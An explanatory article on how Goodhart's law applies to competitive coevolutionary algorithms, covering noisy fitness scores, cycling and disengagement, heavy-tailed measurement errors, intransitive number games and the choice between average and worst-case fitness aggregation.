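# Goodhart's law in competitive evolutionary search

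## Fitness scores, goals and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to guide their choices. Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods guided almost entirely by a measure. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and breeds from those with high scores. In competitive evolutionary search, the scores come from contests with other candidates, which are also evolving. For example, a chess program scores well if it beats the other chess programs in the run. The designer wants a program that plays good chess and uses these wins as a proxy for that. Researchers have known since the 1990s that the proxy can fail, and they have their own terms for the failures.

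### One generation, with and without opponents

An evolutionary algorithm usually starts from random candidates, which may be lists of numbers, the settings of a robot's controller or whole programs. In each generation, it scores every candidate with a fitness function and picks parents, with better odds for higher scorers. It then makes offspring by splicing parents together (crossover) and changing parts of them at random (mutation), and the offspring become the next population. In *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz choose each parent by drawing five candidates at random and keeping the best, a method called tournament selection. They also copy the two best candidates unchanged into the next generation. Their runs last up to 3,000 generations, so even a mild preference for high scores adds up to strong selection for whatever the fitness function rewards.

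In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the fitness function is fixed and a candidate's score does not depend on the rest of the population. In competitive coevolution, a candidate's fitness comes from contests with other evolving candidates, so its score can change as they evolve.

Competitive evolution can work with a single population. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes how Peter Angeline evolved tic-tac-toe players in 1993 by pairing them in a knockout tournament. A player's fitness depended on the matches it won, so Angeline needed no expert player to test them against.

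Other designs use two populations. In 1990 Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order, against a second population of lists that earned fitness by being hard to sort. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) uses the common biological names for the two populations. The "hosts" are the candidate solutions that the designer cares about, and the "parasites" are the tests, meaning any opponents or problems used to tell good candidates from bad ones. These names mean little in a symmetrical game such as chess, where the designer cares about both populations.

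A small model by Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, shows a generation with two populations in full. Each population has 24 members. To score a candidate, the algorithm draws 12 members of the other population at random and counts the share that the candidate beats:

fitness of x = (number of sampled opponents that x beats) / 12

The algorithm scores both populations this way, then applies selection and mutation to each separately. Each new generation meets opponents from the other population's previous generation. Because the algorithm draws a fresh sample for every candidate, two identical candidates can get different scores in the same generation.

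Designers accept this untidiness because they often have no better option. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter on the field, presents coevolution as a method for problems where nobody knows a function that would evaluate a solution. In games, for example, it is easy to see who won but hard to write a formula for how good a player is. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, add that opponents can supply a curriculum, since rivals improve along with the candidates and the training gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises. Opponents may also home in on a candidate's weak points, which random test cases would mostly miss.

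When candidates are scored against evolving opponents, a rising score is ambiguous, because the candidate may have got better or its opponents may have got worse. Nolfi and Pagliuca contrast this with a robot that evolves alone, whose score also varies with starting positions and other chance conditions. Those conditions are not adversarial, so averaging over several trials corrects for most of them. Averaging over more matches with the same opponents does not correct for the choice of opponents.

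### Two kinds of fitness, two gaps

Subjective fitness is a candidate's score against the opponents it happens to meet. It drives selection as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Objective fitness is a candidate's quality by a fixed outside measure, such as its result against all possible opponents. Richter notes that it could in principle be obtained by combining all possible interactions. For most games this would take far too much computation, so toy models are important in this field because researchers can compute both numbers and compare them. In Richter's model, subjective fitness approaches objective fitness if the sample of opponents is large and spread evenly over the whole range of quality. A real run meets neither condition, because the sample is small and the opponents are whatever evolution has left in the population.

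The opponent gap is the difference between how well a player does against its current opponents and how well it does against all the opponents that matter. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors, with half a point for a draw, and 80% of players always choose rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors. A player that always chooses paper averages 0.85 points against this population. Against an even mix of the three, it averages 0.5, as every player does. Selection acts on the 0.85, so paper spreads. Once 80% of players choose paper and 10% choose each of the others, paper averages 0.5 and scissors averages 0.85.

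The designer has to decide what counts as doing well against "all opponents that matter". They might want the best average result, the best worst case, or something else, and researchers call this choice the solution concept. One number may not be enough to describe a player. *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, which presents work by De Jong and Bucci, uses a tiny version of Nim in which the second player has only nine distinct strategies. Two numbers are enough to work out a first player's result against all nine, but a single win rate would lose some of that information.

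The rules gap is the difference between winning under the rules as coded and doing what the designer meant. For example, a designer who wants skilled racing drivers but codes a win as crossing the line first may get drivers that ram their rivals off the track. A designer can know exactly what they want without knowing how to write it as a scoring function. Sipper and colleagues warn more generally against confusing the objective of a search with the function that scores it.

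Using more opponents, and more varied ones, should narrow the opponent gap, but it doesn't change the rules gap, because the same code decides every match. Ramming rivals may well work against every possible opponent, and a driver that does it would then have excellent objective fitness without doing what the designer wanted. Objective fitness is itself a proxy for the designer's goal, though usually a much better one than the score that drives selection.

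### The characteristic failures

In cycling, a population returns to strategies it had abandoned, winning at each step without lasting gain. In disengagement, one side wins or loses every contest, so scores no longer separate better candidates from worse ones. In overspecialisation, candidates become good against current opponents but weak against others. In a mediocre stable state, rivals keep scoring well against each other without improving. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) warns that this can look like competition.

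Much of the cycling comes from intransitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, point out that researchers often cannot tell whether their problem contains such loops. They also found that strategies with several dimensions of skill can also cause oscillation. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge link overspecialisation to problems with several objectives, and disengagement to problems that are easier for one side than for the other.

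Richter traces cycling, overspecialisation and disengagement to the same uncertainty about whether progress in subjective fitness is also progress in objective fitness. This explanation fits cycling and overspecialisation very well, but disengagement is slightly different. When it occurs, every member of a population has the same score, so the score becomes uninformative rather than misleading, and the population drifts.

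*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) gives a small example of a score that falls as objective fitness rises. In a game with random outcomes, one player's rating, which represents objective fitness, rose from 1600 to 1630 to 1642 while its tournament score fell from 4 to 3 to 1. Selection on the tournament score would have favored this player less as it improved.

### From a remark on monetary policy to a taxonomy

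Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated his law in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply and inflation move together, start controlling the money supply in order to control inflation, and find that the two no longer move together. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its broader, best-known wording in a 1997 paper about audits of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, which arguably came before Goodhart's, concerns social indicators. The more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

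None of these sentences explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its model, a regulator faces a set of possible states. A goal G gives each state s a number, its true worth. The regulator cannot act on G directly and instead uses a metric M, which also gives each state a number. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the states with M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between M and G.

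Evolutionary search fits this frame with little adjustment. The states are candidates, the metric is the fitness function, and the regulator is the designer, acting through the algorithm. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant describe evolution as an important special case of selection pressure, in which the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next. The threshold model describes a single round of selection, whereas evolution repeats the process, refilling the population with variations on the survivors after each round.

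**Regressional Goodhart.** The simple model is M = G + noise, with normally distributed noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also had lucky noise, so its true worth is predictably lower than its score. This happens with any inexact metric. The harm is limited in this model because candidates above a high threshold are still better on average than the rest. If the noise includes rare, enormous errors, they may not be.

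**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes M to values where its old relationship with G no longer holds. This can happen because the metric was a simplification that worked in the ordinary range, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve, or because the relationship itself changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant write the second case as G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a. If y is far below x, a candidate that crosses the boundary gains a little on the metric but loses a lot on the goal.

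**Causal Goodhart.** Causal effects require an intervention, which is an action that changes the process producing the states. Regressional and extremal effects require only that the regulator select among those states. The regulator may intervene on a common cause of goal and metric, on a link in the chain between them, or on the metric itself. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the metric M without improving learning. Even a well-informed regulator can cause this effect. Wind speed is a good guide to where windmills will be profitable, but building enough of them in one place slows the wind.

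**Adversarial Goodhart.** This form involves other agents with their own goals. In one of the models, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where X is an error term. An agent who knows this selects on its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's goal. If X averages zero, M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over all states. But the regulator then keeps the states with high M_R, which tend to have high X, and among those states M_A and G_A are correlated, so the agent has used the regulator's selection for its own ends. A second family of cases starts with an incentive the regulator offers. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after the (possibly legendary) story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

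Garrabrant's own illustrations, in MIRI's *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all draw on the link between height and skill at basketball. Height is the proxy in three of them; in the causal one, height is the goal and skill is the proxy:

- Regressional: height helps, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is 6'3".
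- Extremal: the tallest person on record, at 8'11", had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: aspiring professionals lie about their height.

### What competition adds

A fixed fitness function is a proxy that doesn't change during the search. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested proxies of this kind in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward, and they built many small artificial environments, each with a true reward and a series of proxies at increasing distance from it. They then measured the true reward as they optimised each proxy harder. In 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose at first and later fell. In the others, optimising the proxy fully did not reduce the true reward. These were toy environments with randomly generated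 rewards, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in real projects. The geometry of the problem is more useful, because the proxy and true reward are two fixed directions with a fixed angle between them, and Karwowski and colleagues could use this to derive a rule for when to stop optimising.

Competitive coevolution has no fixed rule for turning candidates into scores, because breeding from winners also changes the pool of opponents. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) observes that a candidate's measured fitness, and even its rank, can change drastically as the opponents drift. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) concludes that any ranking of such candidates is a noisy estimate.

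A moving proxy can also help. If a candidate wins by exploiting a quirk in its opponents, the trick will always work against a fixed set of opponents, but evolving opponents may lose the quirk. Designers hope for this kind of arms race, but each correction depends only on the current opponents. Nolfi and Pagliuca report that robots in early competitive experiments made real progress at first, but later improved against current opponents while getting worse against strategies that opponents would adopt afterwards. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) found no evidence of long-term global progress, meaning progress against all possible opponents, in earlier experiments. Nolfi and Pagliuca obtained such progress in 2025 with algorithms designed to produce it.

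All four of Manheim and Garrabrant's forms can arise in the loop. The regressional form arises because a score rests on a few matches, 12 in Richter's model, so the top scorer owes its place partly to skill and partly to a lucky draw of opponents. The extremal form arises when selection leads both sides to styles of play that no early candidate used, where beating current rivals may have little to do with general strength. The causal form arises because breeding from winners changes the opponents, so a candidate's score can rise only because they got worse. The adversarial form arises when opponents gain fitness from a candidate's defeats, and so evolve into impossible tests or exploit a loophole in the scoring instead of showing which candidates are better.

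The causal and adversarial forms do not fit coevolutionary algorithms exactly. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting from intervening, but a coevolutionary algorithm does both when it chooses parents, because that choice also changes the next generation's opponents. Their adversarial agent, unlike an evolved opponent, knows which metric the regulator uses. Selection over thousands of variants can still produce behaviour that a knowing adversary would have chosen, so "adversarial" describes the result better than the mechanism.

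Competition also changes how the use of a loophole in the rules spreads. In an ordinary evolutionary run, a loophole raises the scores of the candidates that find it. In a competitive run, it also lowers their opponents' scores, so candidates that play as intended score worse even if their play is as good as before. Rivals that copy or counter the loophole do better than those that ignore it, and the whole population can end up adapting to something the designer never meant to reward.

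## How hard selection on noisy matches rewards luck

The regressional form of Goodhart's law applies even when the opponents are a fair sample and the rules reward exactly what the designer wants, because a limited number of matches leaves luck in every score. In a single round of selection, the result is mostly wasted effort. The harm is greater when hard selection continues for many generations, or when the errors in the score differ in kind from ordinary match luck.

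### What 17 wins out of 20 are worth

A player's true win rate is the share of matches it would win if it played the current pool of opponents forever. Suppose these rates average 50% across a large population, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each player gets 20 matches. Luck adds a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125 to the observed win rates. The true rates have a variance of only 0.05² = 0.0025, so luck accounts for about five-sixths of the variance in observed win rates.

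If skill and luck both roughly follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a player's true rate lies much closer to the average than its score does:

expected true rate = 50% + s × (observed rate − 50%)

The shrinkage factor s is the true variance divided by the total variance, here 0.0025 / 0.0150 = 1/6. A player that wins 17 of its 20 matches (85%) therefore has an expected true win rate of about 56%, and it still has about a one in ten chance of being worse than average.

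In this example, s = n / (n + 100) for n matches, so increasing n from 20 to 200 raises s from 1/6 to 2/3. About one player in 500 would score 85% or more over 20 matches. Over 200 matches, a player of the same rank would score only about 67.5%, but its expected true rate would be about 62%. Playing ten times as many matches doubles the top player's expected lead over the average player, from 6 points to 12.

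Playing more matches per player can be worthwhile even if it means testing fewer players. With 10,000 matches available, a designer could give 500 players 20 matches each or 50 players 200 each. The top scorer would have an expected true win rate of about 56% among the 500 and about 59% among the 50.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", which here means applying the shrinkage formula. But the formula can change which parents the algorithm picks only when players have had different numbers of matches. If every player has had 20, it shrinks every score by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. A player who won 60% of 200 matches has an expected true rate of 56.7%, slightly better than that of the player who won 85% of 20. For the same reason, an evolved backgammon player that faced a stream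 of new challengers needed a guard against lucky ones.

The designer also has to know how much skill varies among the players, and this changes during a run. If selection makes the players more alike and the standard deviation of their true rates halves to 2.5 points, the factor becomes n / (n + 400). For 200 matches, it falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

When match luck is the only source of error, an extra win is always evidence of a stronger player. For a player with true win rate p, the odds of getting 18 wins rather than 17 are proportional to p / (1 − p), which rises with p. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) similarly shows that if the goal is normally distributed and the noise is independent and either normal or confined to a narrow range, the true score must rise whenever the proxy does. In the paper's experiments the true score did not always rise, so either the noise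 had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

### Tight selection over many generations

Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, studied what happens when selection on noisy scores repeats indefinitely. Their model comes from population genetics and has no contests. Each individual has a genotype, a number that its offspring inherit with a random mutation, and a phenotype, which is the genotype plus random noise, or luck, that offspring don't inherit. In each generation, the K individuals with the highest phenotypes survive and produce N offspring in total. In a competitive search, the genotype would be a player's true strength and the phenotype its score.

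The model measures how tight selection is by γ = log K / log N, with lower values for tighter selection. In a population of 100,000, γ = 0.8 means that 10,000 individuals survive, γ = 0.5 means about 316 and γ = 0.2 means 10. A second number, μ, is the typical size of a mutation divided by the typical size of the noise. Talyigás and colleagues derived a formula for the speed of evolution in very large populations, using mutations and noise whose probabilities fall off exponentially with size. When the noise is three times as large as the mutations (μ = 1/3), the formula becomes very simple:

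speed = γ, if γ is below 1/2

speed = 1 − γ, if γ is above 1/2

Speed here is the rise in the average genotype per generation, in units of log N. Tightening selection speeds up evolution until γ reaches 1/2 and slows it down after that. In a population of 100,000, keeping 10 survivors would give the same speed as keeping 10,000, which is 40% of the speed from keeping 316 (γ = 1/2). These figures are rough, because finite populations approach the formula very slowly as they grow.

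Talyigás and colleagues call the looser side of the peak "selection of the fittest" and the tighter side "selection of the luckiest". In a large population, the best genotype almost certainly survives on the looser side and is almost certainly lost on the tighter side. On the tighter side, the phenotype needed to survive is higher than any genotype in the population, so every survivor needs exceptional luck. The few individuals with outstanding genotypes will probably have ordinary luck and be eliminated. Slightly weaker individuals are far more numerous, so some of them will be lucky enough to survive.

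The population also loses diversity. Using a closely related model, Talyigás and colleagues estimate that under selection of the luckiest, two random individuals have a common ancestor only about 1/μ generations back, regardless of the population size N. When μ = 1/3, that is about three generations. Under selection of the fittest, the number of generations grows with log N. This helps explain why a single round of selection doesn't reveal the problem. The shrinkage example took the spread of skill as given, but in this model selection determines how much spread is left for the next round.

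If the noise is smaller than the mutations (μ above 1), selection does not favor the luckiest, and tighter selection is always faster. Simulations with normally distributed noise showed the same two regimes as the exponential case. A search with few matches per player should therefore keep more parents than a search with many. The best-of-five tournaments that Sipper and colleagues used are fairly gentle by this standard. It is uncertain how well the model applies to competitive search, because its noise does not depend on who else is in the population, and its survivors do not become one another's opponents.

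### Errors with heavy tails

Match luck is a mild kind of error because very large errors are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied other kinds. Their measure is again the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and they ask what happens to G as they keep fewer and fewer of the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

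When the goal and the measurement error are independent and normally distributed, the survivors' average goal value keeps rising as selection gets harder. The correlation between measure and goal among the survivors falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Selection becomes inefficient but not harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

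A power-law error has a heavy tail, so enormous errors are rare but do occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined one with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection tightened, the average goal rose at first and then fell back to its value without selection. At extreme thresholds, nearly every survivor passes because of an enormous error, which is equally likely for bad and good candidates. Strong Goodhart in this case means losing all the gain from selection, but the average cannot fall any lower if the error is independent of the goal, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

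The effect of hard selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores mostly reflect real quality, and the measure becomes more reliable at the top. If the error's tail is much heavier, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive even if the measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

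These results change if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every candidate, but has its heaviest tail among the worst ones. Tightening selection then makes the average goal fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption for normal distributions too. If the designer keeps only candidates with M above a high threshold m, then

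average goal ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With c = 0 the fraction is the shrinkage factor from the match example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which ensures that the goal rises with the threshold. Without that assumption, normal errors can be harmful as well. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, so the goal falls as the measure rises. Something like this could happen in a competitive search if a trick wins many matches against the current opponents but weakens a player against everyone else.

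Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which poor candidates tend to have the largest errors. As selection tightens, the goal falls to its minimum value, and it falls faster if the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer. They built this dependence between error and quality into the example, so it proves that such cases can exist but doesn't show how common they are.

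El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops can produce heavy-tailed errors. They simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how much users' tastes shift towards what they have already seen. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this toy example as suggestive rather than compelling. Competitive search also has a feedback loop, because the winners become the next opponents.

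### An error that offspring inherit

Offspring don't inherit a player's luck, but they can inherit a habit that raises scores without serving the goal. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) models this for human institutions, such as a profession in which scientists compete on publication counts. Each of 100 agents has a "practice", a direction between a proxy axis and a goal axis that are 45° apart. An agent that aims straight at the goal gets only 71% of the proxy score it would get by aiming the same effort straight at the proxy.

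The level of competition, c, is the share of agents that count as losers at each step. At c = 0.9, only the top 10% on the proxy are safe. Losers risk removal. The offspring of a randomly chosen winner replaces each removed agent and inherits its parent's practice with a small mutation. Agents also choose how hard to work, weighing the benefits against the effort.

Over 100 steps, stronger competition widened the gap between proxy and goal performance. Agents with goal-directed practices were more likely to give up because they couldn't reach the winning threshold, and selection replaced them with the offspring of more proxy-directed agents. But competition also made many agents work harder, so goal performance was highest at a moderate level of competition, about c = 0.6, beyond which too many agents were discouraged.

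*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) describes an earlier version of the model, which ran for 10,000 steps with agents that also cared about the goal for its own sake. Their practices ended up about equally proxy-directed at every level of competition, and stronger competition mainly made them reach that point sooner. The wider gap in the 100-step runs may therefore partly reflect how fast practices were changing rather than where they would have settled.

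Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions. The angle between the axes never changes, so an agent can always score more for the same effort by turning away from the goal. Offspring inherit practices, so selection is almost bound to favour turning away. They don't inherit talent, so competition can retain talented agents but can't produce more talented ones. A game-playing program, by contrast, passes on its skill as well as its tricks, and selection could improve both. The drift towards the proxy is therefore weak evidence about competitive search in general. The finding about the best level of competition is more informative, because that level depends on how effort, discouragement and selection interact.

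### What more matches can repair

Braganza's agents compete on exact proxy scores, so measuring them more often would not have narrowed the gap. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the same distinction for machine learning. Training on a finite sample causes one kind of error, and an objective that doesn't capture what the developer wants causes another, which would remain even if training satisfied the objective perfectly.

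In a competitive search, playing more matches reduces the luck in each score, so a designer can select more strictly before luck largely determines which candidates are chosen. But extra matches against the current opponents don't narrow the opponent gap or the rules gap.

Extra matches can make these problems worse. In the model of Talyigás and colleagues, less noise always speeds up evolution towards whatever the phenotype measures. If the highest scorers win through a loophole, more accurate scores will make the loophole spread faster.

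## Number games in which winners get worse

A population can get worse even when its matches involve no luck and the rules contain no mistake. Researchers study this with number games, in which each player is one or more numbers and a fixed comparison decides every contest. The numbers show a player's true quality, so researchers can easily check whether each win was also an improvement. Watson and Pollack introduced three such games in 2001.

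### One number, then two

In the simplest game, each player is a single number, the higher number wins, and the goal is a high number. The winner is always better than the loser, so a series of wins can't lead to a worse player. But a player's score may still be a poor measure of its quality. In Richter's model, the score is the share of sampled opponents that the player beats, which matches true quality only if the sample is large and evenly spread. For example, if the opponents' qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a player of quality 0.7 beats 70% of them. When Richter drew 100 opponents from an evenly spread population of 400, the scores followed the true qualities quite closely.

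With only 12 opponents, as in his actual runs, the score of a player of quality 0.7 varies by about 0.13 either way depending on which opponents are drawn. A larger sample would reduce this variation but would not spread the opponents out, and selection tends to bunch them together. If they all have qualities between 0.40 and 0.45, players of quality 0.5 and 0.9 both score 1, players of quality 0.1 and 0.35 both score 0, and only players within that range can get scores in between.

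Competition can make the bunching worse. In Richter's competitive version, one population searches for the maximum and the other for the minimum, so each increasingly faces opponents from the opposite end of the range. Once the populations no longer overlap, all members of a population get the same score. This is the disengagement that designers of harder and easier tests try to prevent.

The second game gives each player several numbers and decides a contest on the dimension where the two players differ most. With two numbers, the player with the higher sum always wins, because the larger difference outweighs the smaller one. Funes and Pujals therefore treat it as a "sum game" in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*.

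The winner is still the better player if the goal is a high sum, but selection can let one of the numbers fall. A player at (40, 10) beats opponents at (20, 10) on the first number, and would still beat them if its second number fell to −9. Selection does nothing to prevent that drop. If the opponents later catch up on the first number, the second matters again, and the population has to regain what it lost. This is one way several dimensions of skill could produce oscillation without any intransitive loop.

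### Three players in a circle

The intransitive game has the same kind of players, but the dimension on which they differ *least* decides the contest. Suppose the designer wants a high sum, and take the players a = (1, 6), b = (4, 5) and c = (2, 4), whose sums are 7, 9 and 6.

| Contest | Difference on first number | Difference on second number | Deciding number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 | 1 | second (6 against 5) | a |
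| c against a | 1 | 2 | first (2 against 1) | c |
| b against c | 2 | 1 | second (5 against 4) | b |

If a population of b players produces a mutant a, the mutant will win and spread. If one of the a players then produces a mutant c, c will win and spread too. Each newcomer has beaten the players it replaced, yet quality has fallen from 9 to 7 to 6. A mutant b would now beat the c players and return the population to its starting point.

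The fall would appear under any sensible measure of quality, not just the sum, because player b has a higher number than c on both dimensions. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, cycling through the three strategies doesn't lower quality, because they are equally good.

Playing more matches would not help, because every result is certain. A tournament among the three would not help either, because each player would win once and lose once, so all three would get the same score. Comparing c with b would reveal the decline, but a population that has moved from b to a to c no longer contains any b players. Designers who keep archives of past opponents are trying to preserve such comparisons.

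Watson and Pollack found that intransitive number games can produce cycling in the search, but they do not have to. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* separates static intransitivity, a property of the game's rules, from coevolutionary intransitivity, in which the quality of successive generations cycles. Whether the first leads to the second depends on which mutants appear and how often they win.

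### When winning steps add up to progress

Funes and Pujals worked this out for about the simplest coevolutionary algorithm possible. It keeps one player, a point with two coordinates. It generates a mutant at a random point within distance 1 of the player, replaces the player if the mutant wins, and repeats forever. They assumed the pattern of winning and losing directions is the same around every point, so each game can be drawn as a circle cut into winning and losing slices.

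The result depends on the average winning step, which is the centre of mass of the winning slices. Winning steps are independent draws from the same distribution, so after n steps the average movement has grown in proportion to n, but the random scatter around it only in proportion to √n. The player therefore moves steadily in the direction of the average step, unless that average is exactly zero, in which case the player wanders at random.

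The intransitive game passes this test. Its winning slices cover half the circle. In half of that area, mutants are better on both numbers, and in the other half they gain a little on one number and lose more on the other. So half of all winning mutations lower the sum, and two winning mutations in a row both lower it a quarter of the time, as in the path from b to a to c. But the average winning mutation adds about 0.12 to each number, because gains on one number partly offset losses on the other. After 100 winning mutations, the sum has risen by about 25 on average, with a standard deviation of less than 7.

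The loops in this game therefore slow the search but don't stop it. In the sum game, the average winning mutation adds about 0.30 to each number, so the intransitive game progresses at about 41% of that speed. The path from b to a to c is possible, but it is not the average result when mutations are equally likely in all directions.

Funes and Pujals also analysed a "focusing game", which they credit to Anthony Bucci. A mutant wins if it is higher than the current player on at least one of the two numbers. A mutant at (6, 1) beats a player at (5, 5), even though the sum falls from 10 to 7, and a mutant at (5, 5) would also beat a player at (6, 1). Winning mutations again raise both numbers on average, so the simple algorithm makes progress.

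Two other games turn out worse. In the balanced game, the winning slices are arranged so evenly that their average is zero, and the player keeps returning close to any place it has left. Funes and Pujals regard such perfect balance as having probability zero among all possible games.

The deceiving game doesn't depend on such a coincidence. Suppose that a newcomer wins by moving north-east or north-west but loses by moving almost due north. By symmetry, a move almost due south wins, but such moves are rare if the range of such directions is narrow. The eastward and westward parts of the winning steps cancel out over time, and the player ends up far to the north. Its early ancestors then lie almost due south of it, so the probability that it loses to an early ancestor approaches 1 as the run goes on, even though every player beat its immediate predecessor.

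A bigger population helps in deceptive games but not in balanced ones. Funes and Pujals considered a version that generates many mutants at once, holds a tournament among them and keeps the winner. As the number of mutants grows, the winner's step points more reliably towards the middle of the largest winning slice, so the player no longer drifts into a losing direction. Another version, which accepts a newcomer only if it beats each of the last N players, tends towards the same direction. Both versions still wander aimlessly in a balanced game. The paper only sketches the full proofs, which cover symmetrical games with three winning slices.

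All of this assumes the numbers can rise forever. If the players are confined to a bounded region, there may be a best point that beats all the others, and the simple algorithm can approach it but never settle there. Take a square whose top right corner is the best point in the intransitive game. When the player is 0.1 away from the corner on both numbers, nearly all the mutants that are better on both numbers lie outside the square. Of the winning mutants that trade a small gain for a larger loss, about a quarter still lie inside it. As a result, about 95% of the winning mutations available there lower the sum. Funes and Pujals suggest shrinking the mutations near the boundary, which would restore some of the balance between the two kinds.

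These games are less artificial than they look. In *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution*, Bucci and Pollack prove that a large class of coevolution problems can be rewritten as games in which players compare numbers on several dimensions. Funes and Pujals argue that any intransitive game with continuous parameters looks like a sliced circle within a small enough region. In a real game, however, the pattern of slices may change between regions, so steady progress in one does not guarantee progress in the next.

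### Scoring by the average or by the worst contest

The designer must also choose how to combine a player's results into one score. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023), in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, compared two common methods, taking the average result and taking the worst, and proved that the choice between them can determine whether the search succeeds in a reasonable time.

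Their game, Bilinear, has two populations. One chooses a whole number x and wants a high payoff, and the other chooses a whole number y and wants a low one. The payoff is

g(x, y) = xy − αx − βy = (x − β)(y − α) − αβ

where α and β are constants. The goal is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Here it is x = β and y = α. It is simpler to measure each player by its distance from the equilibrium, u = x − β and v = y − α, so that the payoff is uv minus a constant. The first population wants u and v to have the same sign, and the second wants them to have opposite signs.

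This conflict makes the populations cycle. When v is positive, the first population gains by increasing u. Once u is positive, the second gains by reducing v until it is negative. The first population then gains by reducing u, and so on. If u is plotted horizontally and v vertically, the point (u, v) moves clockwise around the equilibrium.

The algorithm keeps one parent on each side. In each generation, each parent produces λ offspring, half higher than the parent and half lower, at random distances that are usually short. Every offspring plays against every offspring of the other side, and the one with the best score on each side becomes the next parent.

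Under average scoring, an offspring's score is u times the average v of its opponents, minus the constant. If that average is positive, the offspring with the largest u scores best, and if it is negative, the one with the smallest u does. Average scoring does not take distance from the equilibrium into account. Suppose the first population's offspring have u = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their opponents have v = −1, 0, 1 and 2. The average v is 0.5, so average scoring picks u = 3, even though one of the offspring has the equilibrium value u = 0.

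Scoring each player by its worst contest picks u = 0. If we leave out the constant, which is the same for everyone, the player with u = 3 gets −3 against the opponent with v = −1, while the player with u = 0 gets 0 against everybody. Both methods use the same contests.

The average fails because the pair's total distance from the equilibrium grows when it crosses from one quarter of the plane to the next. In most generations, one side moves towards the equilibrium and the other moves away from it by the same expected distance. If both sides move by 5, the pair might go from (20, 10) to (25, 5), and the total distance stays at 30. But from (20, 2), the same steps lead to (25, −3), and the total distance grows from 22 to 28. The second side overshot the equilibrium, while the first kept moving outwards because its opponents' average was still positive.

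Because this happens at almost every crossing, the circle tends to widen. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre prove that a search starting at distance d from the equilibrium needs a number of generations at least exponential in d to find it, except with a probability exponentially small in d. The proof requires λ to be no more than some fixed power of d and the longest steps to be at least about 2 on average. Within that limit on λ, testing against more opponents does not avoid the exponential time, because the average still shows only which side of α they are on.

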